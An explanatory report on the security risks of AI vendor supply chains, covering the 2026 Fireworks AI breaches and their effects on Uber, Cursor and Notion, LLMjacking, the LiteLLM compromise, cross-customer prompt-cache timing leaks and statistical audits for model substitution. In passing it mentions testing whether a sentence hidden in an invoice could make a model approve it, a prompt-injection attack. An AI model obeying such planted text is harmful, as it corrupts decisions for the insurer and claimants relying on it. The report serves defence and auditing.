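# Security risks of buying machine learning as a service: opaque vendors, shared models and hidden labour

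## What does an organisation depend on when it buys machine learning as a service?

Machine learning as a service is access to a trained model over a network. A vendor runs the model, and the customer sends text, images or other data, gets an output back, and usually pays by use. The customer never holds the model. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, expected this to become the main way organisations adopt AI, because connecting to a service takes so little money and effort.

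A model's behaviour comes from its weights, a very large set of numbers. During training, a computer runs the model on many examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, more specialised set of examples to make a general model better at one job, such as reading hospital letters. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers publish their weights ("open weights"), while others keep them secret and sell only access. Customers reach a rented model through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which one program sends a request to another and gets a reply.

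### Why organisations buy

A single organisation, often a single researcher, used to handle every step of machine learning, from collecting the data to testing the finished model (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, *AI Supply Chains*, 2025). Researchers began relying on others for data work early on. Public datasets such as ImageNet spared them the labelling, and paid services such as Mechanical Turk then let anyone order it. Training followed once researchers had learned to adapt an existing model to a new task instead of starting from nothing. After 2022, general-purpose models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini made it normal to build on somebody else's model.

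The economic case for dividing the work among firms is that each gets good at one part of the job and costs fall. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues regard this split as healthy growth. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, agree that it is efficient and add that specialisation makes firms dependent on one another.

According to the Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), building a generative model in-house is so expensive, and requires such scarce staff, that financial firms often choose between somebody else's pre-trained model and no generative AI at all. A firm that uses a pre-trained model can download open weights and run them on its own machines, which the board, a body that coordinates national financial authorities, counts as a way to depend less on particular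 providers. The firm then no longer depends on rented computers, but it still depends on everyone who made the model.

EIOPA (2026), the European Union's insurance authority, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that they relied heavily on outside suppliers for generative AI. Nearly two-thirds already used the technology, though most had not gone beyond trials. Their main motives were efficiency and lower costs, and typical uses included extracting data from invoices and medical reports. A law firm's summary of the survey, DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), reports that 21% of respondents fine-tune a model on their own data, 38% give a model extra documents with each query without changing its weights, and 27% use a model as supplied. Even the systems that insurers develop themselves for core business are mostly applications built on an existing model.

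### One claim and the chain behind it

After a car accident, a policyholder sends a hypothetical insurer a claim form, some photographs, a garage invoice and a letter from a hospital. The insurer wants the dates, sums and injury recorded in its claims system, with a short summary for the person handling the claim.

The insurer bought its claims application from a small software firm. The application adds its own written instructions to the documents and sends everything off for processing, so the software firm handles all the text and images. The firm also holds a credential (a password, key or token that gives access to a system) because the application has to write its results into the insurer's database.

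The bundle goes first to a gateway, a service that passes requests on to one or more model providers. The software firm uses one so that it can switch models without rewriting its code. The gateway needs a working key for every provider it can reach, and it usually handles the claim in readable form. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) classes firms that run such services as intermediaries. They operate between other suppliers, rarely deal with end users, and can make a supply chain much more complicated as more of their services are added.

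The gateway sends the claim to an inference provider, a firm that runs models, often ones it did not train, and returns their outputs. The insurer gives the provider the documents and trusts it to run the model it advertises and to delete the hospital letter when it has promised to.

The inference provider in turn rents its chips and storage from a cloud company, so the documents pass through that company's machines. The insurer may already depend on the same company for other services. Cobbe and colleagues sketch a chain in which one large provider hosts the customer's application, hosts an AI service, and supplies another AI service further along.

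The inference provider runs a model using weights that the model developer trained, and the insurer trusts the developer to have left nothing harmful in them. If the developer published the weights, it may never receive the claim. A developer that runs its own service is also the inference provider, so it does receive the claim. Cobbe and colleagues note that some providers use customers' inputs to test and refine their models, in which case the claim can travel further.

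It can go to a data vendor, a firm that recruits people to write, label, rank or review data and sells the results to developers. The vendor receives instructions, sample material and logins to the developer's labelling tools. A data worker, often poorly paid and without job security, then decides whether, say, a model's summary of a hospital letter is right. The letter may be a real patient's. The worker's judgement goes into later training, and the insurer will eventually rely on it.

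Cen and colleagues define an actor as upstream of another if it provides inputs that "materially enable" the other's AI activities, and the recipient as downstream. Our insurer has a contract with the software firm, which is therefore its direct supplier, also called a third party. The gateway is a fourth party, a supplier's supplier with whom the insurer has no contract. The Financial Stability Board uses the term "nth-party" for suppliers at any distance.

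"Chain" is a simplification, and Cen and colleagues prefer "network". If a claims handler corrects a bad summary and the correction is used in training, the insurer becomes a supplier to its own supplier. Cobbe and colleagues stress that the route can also change from one request to the next. The gateway may send the next claim to a different provider, and a photograph may trigger a call to a separate image service. An accurate list of suppliers can therefore go out of date even if the insurer changes nothing.

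### Three kinds of exposure

A security exposure is a way for secrets to leak, outputs to go wrong or a service to disappear. Security engineers call these losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

The insurer loses confidentiality if a stranger reads the hospital letter in a gateway's logs. It loses integrity if something corrupts the result, so that the system records a broken wrist as a sprain or approves an invoice it should have queried. It loses availability if the service stops and claims pile up.

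Attackers can cause all three, but the last two also happen without one. Cobbe and colleagues point out that providers' standard terms commonly reserve the right to change, withdraw or cancel a service at will. An upstream update can make a downstream product behave unexpectedly, and Hopkins, Cen and colleagues add that the downstream firm may be unable to undo the effect by changing its own part. They call this "dispersed control". For example, the software firm could spend weeks rewriting its instructions to the model without restoring the old behaviour.

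### When no line of code is wrong

Suppose a software bug makes the application drop the decimal point from a garage invoice, so €1,250.00 becomes €125,000. An engineer can reproduce the bug, find the faulty line of code and fix it.

Suppose instead that the model keeps confusing two kinds of spinal injury. Months earlier, a data worker labelling hospital letters noticed that the guidelines treated the two as the same injury. The worker was paid per finished letter and had nobody to tell. The data vendor was paid for delivering on time. The developer checked whether the workers agreed with one another, and they did, because they all followed the same guidelines. Neither the software firm nor the insurer knew that the guidelines existed.

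The failure came from who knew about the problem, what each party was paid to do, and who could afford to refuse the work. No line of code was faulty, and everyone kept to their contract. This kind of failure is called sociotechnical because it arises from the people, contracts and incentives around a technology as much as from the technology itself.

The buyer's power to refuse matters too. A provider with many customers depends little on any one of them, while a customer may depend on the provider for something essential to its business. Cobbe and colleagues connect this imbalance with the "take-it-or-leave-it" contracts that providers typically offer. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues observe, however, that large corporate users can have real influence over model and infrastructure providers, even though users in general see little of what happens upstream. A multinational insurer might therefore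 get answers from a provider that a regional insurer would not.

### The accountability horizon

Cobbe and colleagues treat accountability as a mechanism in which an actor explains its actions to a body, such as a regulator, that can judge the explanation and impose consequences. Most earlier work on AI looked at one organisation at a time. They argue that this no longer fits, because a rented system's output comes from an "algorithmic supply chain" of several organisations joined by flows of data. Typically none of them controls the whole chain, and some may not know that the others exist.

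Each actor in the supply chain knows whom it deals with directly and perhaps whom those firms deal with in turn. Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of this knowledge the accountability horizon. The insurer knows about the software firm and, if it asks, perhaps the gateway. At the other end of the chain, the developer may not know that anyone uses its model to read injury claims.

This makes risk hard to assess. Judging whether a model suits injury claims requires knowing how the developer trained and tested it and what the insurer does with the output, and often nobody knows both. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that the horizon makes effective risk management "difficult if not impossible", which seems a little too strong. The insurer could run a thousand old claims through the service and count the errors without knowing how the model was trained. But it would still not learn where the documents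 went, or how the model behaves on inputs unlike those in the test.

Many AI products contain a system prompt, a hidden standing instruction that takes precedence over what the user types. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position is Power* that the model's developer writes one, the firm that builds the application adds its own, and each typically sees only its own. The end user sees neither. To test whether placement matters, they gave six commercial models information about 50 demographic groups, sometimes in the system prompt and sometimes in the user's message. All six models described the groups with more bias when the information was in the system prompt. Newer models may behave differently, but a claims handler still could not tell whether a sentence in the software firm's instructions was biasing the summaries.

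Hopkins, Cen and colleagues define the horizon mathematically. They represent every model and dataset as a point, with an arrow from each to whatever someone makes from it. An actor can see *m* arrows back, and a hidden interaction is a link among upstream components that lies beyond those *m* steps. If the software firm fine-tunes a model on old claims bought from a data vendor, and *m* = 1, it can see the model and the claims but not that the vendor drew the claims from a collection on which the developer had already trained the model. The overlap may make the model overconfident on similar material, and the firm has no reason to watch for it.

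This argument rests on how supply chains are structured, and Cobbe and colleagues did not measure how far real firms can see along them. The limited survey evidence points the same way. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority, outside suppliers had implemented a third of all AI uses, up from 17% in 2022. Nearly half of the firms using AI reported only a "partial understanding" of it, which Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* attributes in part to the growth of bought-in systems. Participants at an industry meeting on software security, recorded in *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026), found it hard to choose outside models they could trust, and their teams often fell back on company agreements and internal checks.

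### Why warnings stay upstream

A short horizon would matter less if suppliers passed on what they knew about risks. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why a regulated firm may never hear of a risk its suppliers have built in. The reasons concern agentic systems, which act without waiting for approval, but most of the reasoning applies equally to a model that only reads claims.

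- Suppliers keep the knowledge to themselves, most likely for reasons of commercial confidentiality. A developer may know that its model misreads handwritten dosages and tell nobody outside the company.
- A supplier may not know that it has created a risk. Errors are hard to foresee in a system whose workings nobody can properly explain, and harder still when the system acts on its own.
- The risk may come from a combination of parts and show itself only in use. Imagine that the gateway trims long documents to save money, and that the model tends to fill gaps with plausible text. Each supplier might consider its own part harmless, while the insurer receives a summary of a hospital letter whose last page the model made up.

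These call for different remedies. A customer with enough bargaining power can get a contract that obliges the supplier to disclose what it knows, but this doesn't help when the supplier doesn't know either. To catch the invented last page, somebody has to run the assembled system on real claims and compare the summaries with the letters, and the insurer may be the only party able to do that.

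## How does data held by an AI vendor reach outsiders or other customers?

An outsider could read the hospital letter from the insurer's claim by logging in to a supplier's systems with one of the supplier's own credentials, because the systems would treat the intruder as a member of staff. Another customer could learn something about the letter without breaking in, if the supplier processes both customers' requests on the same systems. The best-documented recent losses involved intruders using supplier credentials, and several of them trace back to one inference provider in October 2026.

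### Two intrusions at Fireworks

Fireworks AI, based in San Mateo, California, runs open-weight models for other companies. According to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, it has more than 10,000 customers. Investors valued it at $17.5 billion in July.

On 6 October, Fireworks AI found that somebody was using its internal credentials without permission. David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, a comparison of the affected companies' statements, explains that the intruder reached environment variables in a limited number of customer accounts. Environment variables are settings that a program reads from outside its code, so developers often use them for keys and passwords. These variables belonged to evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs, and they included API keys and tokens that customers had stored with Fireworks.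 Such a key gives access to whatever system the customer created it for, which may be one that Fireworks doesn't run.

Fireworks' first bulletin stated that the company had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic (the requests customers send and the answers they receive). On 9 November, after an investigation with Unit 42, a team at the security firm Palo Alto Networks, the company expanded its disclosure to include account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, datasets and incomplete model weights. The first bulletin came too early to reassure customers, because "no evidence" of access may only mean that the investigation is unfinished.

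The second intrusion came through one of Fireworks' suppliers, a cloud company that hosted its research and development machines. Attackers hit the cloud company on 23 October and used it the next day to reach the Fireworks machines and run an unauthorised computing job, which exposed more customer data. A Bloomberg report, carried in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), cites an unnamed person who put the breach at tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. The cloud company was a fourth party to Fireworks' customers, and a review of Fireworks' own offices and software might not have covered it.

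Fireworks said it had found no impact on its inference service, its training toolkit or a product called Nexus. None of the three retains customer data by default. According to 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, the company detected the second intrusion on the day it happened and temporarily switched off self-service uploads and downloads of datasets for batch inference and training. Customers who depended on those functions lost access to them, even if nobody had touched their data.

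By mid-November Fireworks had not explained how the intruder first got its internal credentials. David points out that no one has publicly confirmed that a single intrusion caused the losses at Uber, Cursor and Notion, although all three companies trace them to Fireworks.

### Uber's driving licences

*Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver’s License Records* (CyberSec24, 2026) reports that Uber had created a cloud storage environment for Fireworks to use in its work. It contained images of driving licences and the names, home addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers extracted from them. *Uber drivers’ licence data stolen in Fireworks AI hack* (Stan, 2026) says it is unclear why an inference provider had such data. The extracted text suggests that a model was reading scanned documents, much as the insurer's service reads claims, but this is a guess.

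Fireworks found the misuse and began to contain it on 6 October. David's timeline, which draws on Uber's notice to the attorney general of Iowa, puts the access to Uber's data on 7 October. Fireworks told Uber on 9 October, and Uber then cut the connection. So the attackers took the licences after the vendor knew about an intruder but before the customer did. Fireworks may not yet have worked out which customers were in danger, and a warning on 6 October might have come too late anyway, but without one Uber did not know to cut the connection.

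Uber had set up alerts for unauthorised access to this environment. They did not go off because the attackers used Fireworks' own credentials, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Uber Says Hackers Stole Info On Nearly 150K Driver's Licenses* (2026). To catch this kind of theft, the customer has to watch for known accounts behaving oddly, such as by reading far more files than usual or connecting from a new place. Uber said the stolen credentials did not give access to any of its other systems.

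The number of affected drivers is 149,346, though some outlets published a partial count of 7,870 before they had seen the larger figure. Lazzaroni (2026), in *Uber : les données sensibles de près de 150 000 personnes exposées*, reports a filing in Texas on 13 November that gives 149,346 people in the United States. Uber gave Oregon's attorney general the same number as the total it had notified. Stan reached the smaller figure by adding up the notices from South Carolina (3,430 people), Massachusetts (2,567) and Rhode Island (1,873). Uber had also notified residents of California and Illinois without giving a count, so Stan expected the total to rise.

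Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach* (2026) describes a proposed class action that Michal Komorski, a former Uber driver, filed in California on 17 November. Komorski had uploaded his Illinois licence to prove his identity when he signed up to drive. He alleges that Fireworks was responsible for controlling access to the storage and failed to protect it properly. Fireworks is the only defendant, although Uber built the storage and decided to put the licences there. These are allegations so far, but they raise an awkward point about shared arrangements, because Komorski dealt with Uber and had no say in its choice of vendor.

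### How one key led to Cursor's users

Cursor makes a code editor with AI agents that write and change software. It shared data with Fireworks through a bucket, a container for files in cloud storage, and gave Fireworks a read-only key to it. Fireworks exposed that key. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, gives an unusually full account of what happened next.

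The attacker first copied the bucket's contents, which were coding agent traces, or records of what agents and users did during coding sessions. Most were from 2025. They came from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, and Cursor had permission to use them for training. Cursor said fewer than 0.05% of users had traces exposed.

A few of the traces contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove. Cursor reported that this exposed the API credentials of fewer than 0.01% of its customers. Starting with these credentials, the attacker got into some of the online tools that Cursor's staff used. Those tools held archived source code, customer support emails, summaries of some conversations with coding agents, and more credentials that users had sent to the support team.

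On 29 October the attacker used a credential stolen from Cursor's internal systems to tamper with the marketplace where Cursor's users get extensions, small programs that add features to the editor. The marketplace serves stored copies of extensions from a public registry called Open VSX. The attacker replaced its copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, with malicious versions. The original in the registry remained clean, so checking there would not have revealed the tampering. The malicious versions were available for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received one.

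A loss of confidentiality at Fireworks became a loss of integrity on the computers of people who may never have heard of Fireworks. The read-only key worked as intended, since nobody could use it to alter the bucket, but the files it could read contained other credentials with wider powers. The tiny percentages also understate the danger, because one working credential can be enough for an attacker to reach the next system.

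Cursor's *Security notice*, the first public warning, appeared on the day of the attack and identified version 2.1.313 of the extension as malicious. The later account also identified version 2.1.312 as malicious. Cursor warned that uninstalling the extension might not be enough to clean a computer.

Cursor had detected the unauthorised activity through its own monitoring, and it deactivated the vendor's key. As a precaution, it also switched off some of its services, which went well beyond what the evidence required and disrupted features for users. The last activity it saw from the attacker was a blocked attempt on 1 November. Cursor acknowledged its part in the incident, because it had stored and shared the data, issued the credentials and run the systems involved. It has since moved all its inference away from Fireworks and, where possible, restricted the network locations from which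 suppliers can use their credentials.

### Notion's wait

Notion makes software in which teams keep notes, documents and plans. According to its *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Notion used Fireworks to run open-weight models inside its product and to sort chats with its AI assistant into categories for Insights, a feature that helps customers understand how they use AI. Attackers took transcripts of chats that Notion had used for Insights. The theft affected fewer than 1% of workspaces.

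Notion described most of the transcripts as "unattributable" because they had no label showing who had written them or which workspace they came from. They also left out the results of any tools the assistant had used. These omissions give less protection when the chat itself contains identifying details. For example, a chat that includes a customer's name and a draft contract may identify everyone involved. KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026) makes this objection and adds the example of a password typed into a chat. Notion told affected customers to treat the data as exposed and to replace any credentials they had pasted in. According to *Notion Breach Fallout* (Gonzales, 2026), it later reported that API keys for third-party services had also been exposed.

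Fireworks had data to steal even though, KIberblick reports, it had contractually promised Notion to keep none. KIberblick quotes an admission from Notion's help page that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used." An endpoint is the network address to which a customer sends a given kind of request. Fireworks maintains that its inference service retains nothing by default and was unaffected. Both statements could be true if Notion's classification jobs ran in some other way or under non-default settings, but Fireworks did not discuss Notion's case in its update. In either case, Notion had no easy way to check that Fireworks was keeping its promise.

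KIberblick found that Notion's no-retention commitment to large customers covers requests sent to model providers, but not features such as chat history and Insights, for which Notion has to store the data itself. A customer could easily have taken "zero data retention" to mean that no copy of a chat existed anywhere.

Notion blames Fireworks for its loss but doesn't say which of the two intrusions caused it. KIberblick's account links the loss to the second, on 24 October. If that is right, Notion waited 9 days for a first notice and 13 days for a warning about customer data. If the loss came from the earlier intrusion, discovered on 6 October, the waits were 27 and 31 days.

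| Event | Date | Days after 24 October | Days after 6 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks first notifies Notion | 2 November | 9 | 27 |
| Fireworks warns that customer data may be affected | 6 November | 13 | 31 |
| Fireworks confirms the final dataset | 8 November | 15 | 33 |
| Notion contacts affected customers | 9 November | 16 | 34 |

The first notice understated the problem, because it concerned only a small set of data that Notion found to be synthetic test data. Notion still disconnected its systems by the next morning and deleted its data at Fireworks on 4 November. These were sensible steps, but deleting the data could not remove any copy that someone had already taken. Notion discovered the chat transcripts only when Fireworks handed over the affected dataset on 8 November. Until then, Notion was answerable to the people in those chats but had to rely on its vendor to find out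 what had been taken.

Notion and Uber also differ in where the data was. Uber's licences and Cursor's traces were in storage that the customers had set up themselves, so even a vendor that deleted everything on its own machines could have exposed them by losing a key. A promise to keep no data addresses Notion's problem and leaves the other two untouched. (How customers can limit both keys and retention comes later.)

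### Stolen access to models

Fireworks blamed a financially motivated group that sells stolen access to large language models, a trade called LLMjacking. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) notes that it could not check this attribution. Bloomberg reports more narrowly that the evidence ties a criminal group to the early October intrusion, and that Fireworks gave no information about who carried out the later one.

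A thief needs only a working key or token to gain access. Vendors bill the key's owner for usage, so the thief can sell access at any price and still profit. 杨 describes underground gateways that resell this access by forwarding buyers' requests with stolen credentials. To the vendor, this may look like a sudden rise in the customer's own use.

Google's threat intelligence group and Mandiant, its incident-response business, published an account of the trade in early November. Greig reports that they saw individual incidents with fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and that at some organisations the total reached $1 million before anyone revoked the access. At $100,000 a day, charges would reach $1 million in ten days, so a customer that checks only its monthly invoice could find out far too late. These figures describe bad cases and don't show the average loss. The victims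 were in finance, retail, technology and transport, across North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region.

Google compared LLMjacking with cryptojacking, in which criminals secretly use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Cryptojacking drains resources gradually, while LLMjacking can cause a spike in charges within hours. Some groups now specialise in breaking in, then hand over to others that resell the access.

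If Fireworks is right about the motive, the attackers may have been looking for model access and found much more. AI vendors tend to keep keys to models, keys to customers' storage, and the data customers want processed close together. The same credentials could reach driver's licence numbers, which have no obvious use to someone reselling chatbot access.

Fireworks was one of several cases. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that hackers had been stealing AI access tokens for this trade and using AI-assisted tools to speed up their attacks. The three companies in the title supply services to software developers. Google expects criminals to target weaknesses in "model routing middleware", which includes gateways, next.

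### Gateways and other holders of keys

A gateway is an obvious target because it holds many keys. In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, an open-source library that many developers use to build gateways. Its maintainers dated the compromise to 24 March.

The attackers first tampered with Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws. Because LiteLLM's automated build process used Trivy, they obtained a credential for publishing LiteLLM on the Python Package Index, the public site from which developers install Python software. They used it to publish two malicious versions under LiteLLM's real name. Both versions contained code that searched the developer's computer for cloud keys, passwords and other credentials and sent them to the attackers.

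Developers could get the malicious library without choosing LiteLLM, because installing another AI tool that depended on it would fetch it automatically. One of the two malicious versions ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM. The versions were online for hours at most. Mercor, a data vendor that lost data through the compromise, called itself one of thousands of affected companies. That is one victim's estimate, and installation counts would not reliably show how many companies were harmed either, since one organisation may install a package hundreds of times and another may install it on a machine with nothing worth stealing.

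The hypothetical insurer's software firm could have chosen a careful model developer and a careful inference provider, and still have lost the keys to both because a security scanner had compromised the library in the firm's gateway.

Companies that don't run a customer's AI models can still hold the keys to them. Braintrust sells a platform for monitoring AI models, and customers store API keys there so that the platform can call their models. After an intruder compromised one of its accounts, Braintrust asked every customer to replace their stored keys, according to TechCrunch's *AI evaluation startup Braintrust confirms breach*. The company knew of only one affected customer. Its spokesperson confirmed a security incident but said there was "no evidence of a breach", which seems to contradict the article's headline. Replacing every key was still reasonable, because a customer can do that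 faster than an investigator can prove that a key is safe.

Permission to act in someone's account can give an attacker the same access as a key. In April 2026 Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, disclosed an intrusion that it traced to Context.ai, an AI tool used by one of its employees. The attacker went from the tool to the employee's Google work account, and from there into some of Vercel's systems, where customers keep environment variables. Context.ai could put Vercel's customer data at risk without holding it, because the tool was connected to the account of an employee who could reach that data.

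The effects also reached Vercel's customers, including a gateway called AI Stats. AI Stats' *Security Notice* (2026) reports that the company replaced its internal credentials and, as of 21 April, had no evidence of access to its users' data. It could not replace the keys that its customers managed, so it advised them to do so. These customers had this extra work because an employee two companies away had connected an AI tool.

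### What a shared cache can reveal

Information can pass between customers through a shared prompt cache, even if no credential is lost or stolen. The cache stores partly finished work to make repeated requests cheaper and faster.

A language model splits its input, the prompt, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before answering, it calculates a set of intermediate numbers for every token in the prompt. In most current models, the numbers for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts with the same beginning produce the same numbers for that beginning. A provider can save those numbers after the first request and reuse them for the second, so it only has to calculate the rest.

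Suppose the software firm sends 4,000 tokens of instructions with every claim, followed by a hospital letter of 1,000 tokens. With a cache, the model can reuse its work on the instructions and process only the letter, instead of all 5,000 tokens each time. The first word of the answer arrives sooner, and the provider spends less on computing. Writing the rest of the answer takes about as long as it would without a cache.

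Differences in response time can leak information if several customers share a prompt cache. A quick response suggests that somebody has recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. An attacker can only use this to test guesses, and the results are noisy, so it would be a very poor way to read an unknown hospital letter. It is more worrying when there are few possible texts and the fact that someone sent one of them is sensitive.

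Chenchen Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, developed a statistical test for whether a provider shares cached prompts between customers. A single fast response doesn't prove that a prompt was cached, because response times also vary with network traffic and server load. They therefore collected many response times under two conditions. In the first, they sent a prompt and then timed the response to another prompt with the same beginning, which should be quick if the provider had cached the first prompt. In the second, they timed responses to prompts that the provider had no reason to have stored.

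The test starts from the assumption that the provider isn't caching, in which case both groups of times come from the same distribution. For each group, let F(t) be the fraction of responses that arrived within time t. The researchers used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between the two curves:

D = max over t of | F₁(t) − F₂(t) |

For example, if 80% of the first group and 30% of the second arrived within half a second, the gap at that point would be 0.5. The test then gives the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as D if there were no real difference between the groups. When that probability is extremely small, caching is the natural explanation.

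This shows that a cache exists, but the privacy risk depends on who shares it, so the researchers varied the account that sent the first prompt. If the speed-up appears only when the same user sends both prompts, each user has a separate cache. If it also appears between two users at one organisation, users in that organisation share a cache. If it appears between accounts at different organisations, the provider shares the cache across its customers. The researchers controlled the accounts on both sides, so they could measure the sharing without testing for any real customer's text.

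The researchers found caches shared across customers at seven providers, including OpenAI. Information could therefore have leaked between customers at the time of the audits, but the researchers didn't show that anyone had used such a leak against a real customer. A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because a provider might send the two test requests to machines with separate caches, and the test would then miss sharing that sometimes happens.

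The researchers told the providers before publishing, and at least five made changes, such as ending the sharing between organisations or documenting how their caches worked. The count of seven predates these changes, so some of those providers may no longer share caches between organisations. Separate caches save less, because the provider has to repeat work when two customers send the same opening text. A customer such as our software firm still keeps most of the benefit, because its own instructions account for nearly all the repetition.

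Gateways complicate this fix. A provider that keeps a separate cache for each organisation can usually identify an organisation only by the account that sends the request. If a gateway sends many customers' requests through one account, the provider may treat those customers as one organisation and let them share a cache. A customer could then understand the provider's privacy documentation correctly and still be wrong about how its own requests are cached. A gateway can avoid the problem by letting customers use their own provider accounts, or by passing on an identifier that the provider uses to keep their caches separate. The insurer would have to ask the software firm which arrangement the gateway uses, and the software firm may have to ask the gateway's operator.

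## Can a customer tell which model it is being served?

The insurer may not know which model answers its requests either. Suppose it ran a thousand old claims through the service in January and found 12 wrong amounts in the summaries. That error rate applies to the model that wrote those summaries, and may not hold if a different model answers in March.

Security tests also apply only to the model that was tested. Before launch, the software firm might have checked whether a sentence hidden in a garage invoice could make the model approve the invoice. A sentence that failed against that model may work on another. A change of model can therefore corrupt the insurer's results without anyone breaking in or stealing anything.

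### Four ways the answers can change

A claims handler who notices that the service has got worse may not be able to tell whether the cause is an announced update, a silent change, a technical fault or a deliberate swap.

When a vendor announces an update, customers at least know when the model will change. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, announced that from 14 September 2026 it would answer requests for its V4 Pro model with V4.1 Flash, which is smaller and cheaper. The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026) points out that customers would be moved to Flash without changing any code, and could not go back to a Pro model until DeepSeek released a new one. DeepSeek described Flash as better on its own tests, but a model that is better on average could still be worse at hospital letters. Customers had about four days to check this for their own work, and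 an insurer several suppliers removed from DeepSeek might never have seen the notice.

In February 2026, OpenAI made a less visible change by sending some requests for GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2. A subscriber to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, noticed that it had become slower and felt different, turned on the program's logs and found that GPT-5.2 had answered. The subscriber posted the log as *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026) explains that OpenAI screens conversations for suspicious hacking activity and sends flagged requests to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at such work. Legitimate programming often sets off the screening. The same document shows that OpenAI was still adding notices about rerouting to its products after the rerouting had begun. The subscriber could discover the change because each reply contained the model's name, but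 a dishonest vendor could put any name there.

Sometimes the vendor doesn't know either. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three faults that made its Claude models worse for some users. In one, Anthropic's systems sent short requests to servers meant for very long ones. This affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 when it began on 5 August, and 16% in the worst hour on 31 August, after a routine change to load balancing. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third could exclude the most probable next word from a model's choices.

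Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and the company's privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Misrouting was much rarer for customers who used the same model through Amazon's cloud, peaking at 0.18% of requests. Customers therefore couldn't rely on the model's name to know what they were getting. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* describes a similar bug at OpenAI that made answers switch language mid-sentence and affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

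Deliberate substitution means billing for one model and serving another. One motive, according to Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, is to save money. A model with 70 billion weights fills 140 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per weight, and half as much if the provider rounds each weight to fit into one byte. This rounding, known as quantization, makes the model cheaper to run and usually changes its answers only slightly. A provider could go further and serve a much smaller model. Cai and colleagues add that a provider may also divert requests because the right model is busy. A customer who tests the answers can detect a mismatch but can't tell why the provider switched models.

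### The audit as a hypothesis test

The obvious checks work badly. A customer can ask the model what it is, but when Cai and colleagues gave Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models a hidden instruction to call themselves Llama, the models generally complied. A customer can also give the model an exam, but quantization, which rounds the model's weights, barely changes the score. Llama 3 70B got 78.2% on a test of general knowledge before quantization and 77.8% after. Finally, the customer could run its own copy of the model, turn off the randomness in both copies and compare the texts. When Cai and colleagues tried this with 100 queries, the commercial services' texts never exactly matched their own, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

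They therefore treat the audit as a statistical test. Let x be a prompt of the kind the customer sends. Let P_spec(y | x) be the probability that the advertised model gives the answer y, and P_actual(y | x) the probability that the service does. The auditor chooses between two hypotheses:

H₀: P_actual(y | x) = P_spec(y | x) for every such prompt (the vendor is honest)

H₁: P_actual(y | x) ≠ P_spec(y | x) for some of them (something has changed)

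As in the test for shared caches, the auditor calculates how likely a difference this large would be if H₀ were true. The auditor rejects H₀ if this probability, the p-value, is at or below a limit chosen in advance, usually 5%.

A test of which model a vendor is serving can reject an honest vendor's claim (a false positive) or accept the claim of a vendor that has swapped the model (a false negative). Either error is easy to avoid by allowing more of the other. For example, a test that accepts every claim produces no false positives but misses every substitution. A test's power is the probability that it catches a real substitution, so passing a low-power test is weak evidence that the vendor is serving the model it claims.

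### Testing whether two sets of answers match

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a test that needs only text. It works as follows.

1. The auditor picks 25 prompts, then collects ten answers to each from a trusted copy of the model and ten from the service. The settings have to be the same for both.
2. The auditor measures the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token.
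3. The auditor averages these similarities within each set and between the sets, and combines them into a single number, the maximum mean discrepancy: MMD² = (average within the trusted set) + (average within the service's set) − 2 × (average between the sets).
4. The auditor mixes all the answers together, deals them at random into two new sets, and calculates the number again. Repeating this a thousand times shows how large a discrepancy chance alone produces.

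Suppose two trusted answers agree at 12 positions on average, as do two answers from the service, but a trusted answer and one from the service agree at only 9. The discrepancy is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If only 8 of the 1,000 random deals give 6 or more, the p-value is about 0.8%, and the auditor rejects the vendor's claim.

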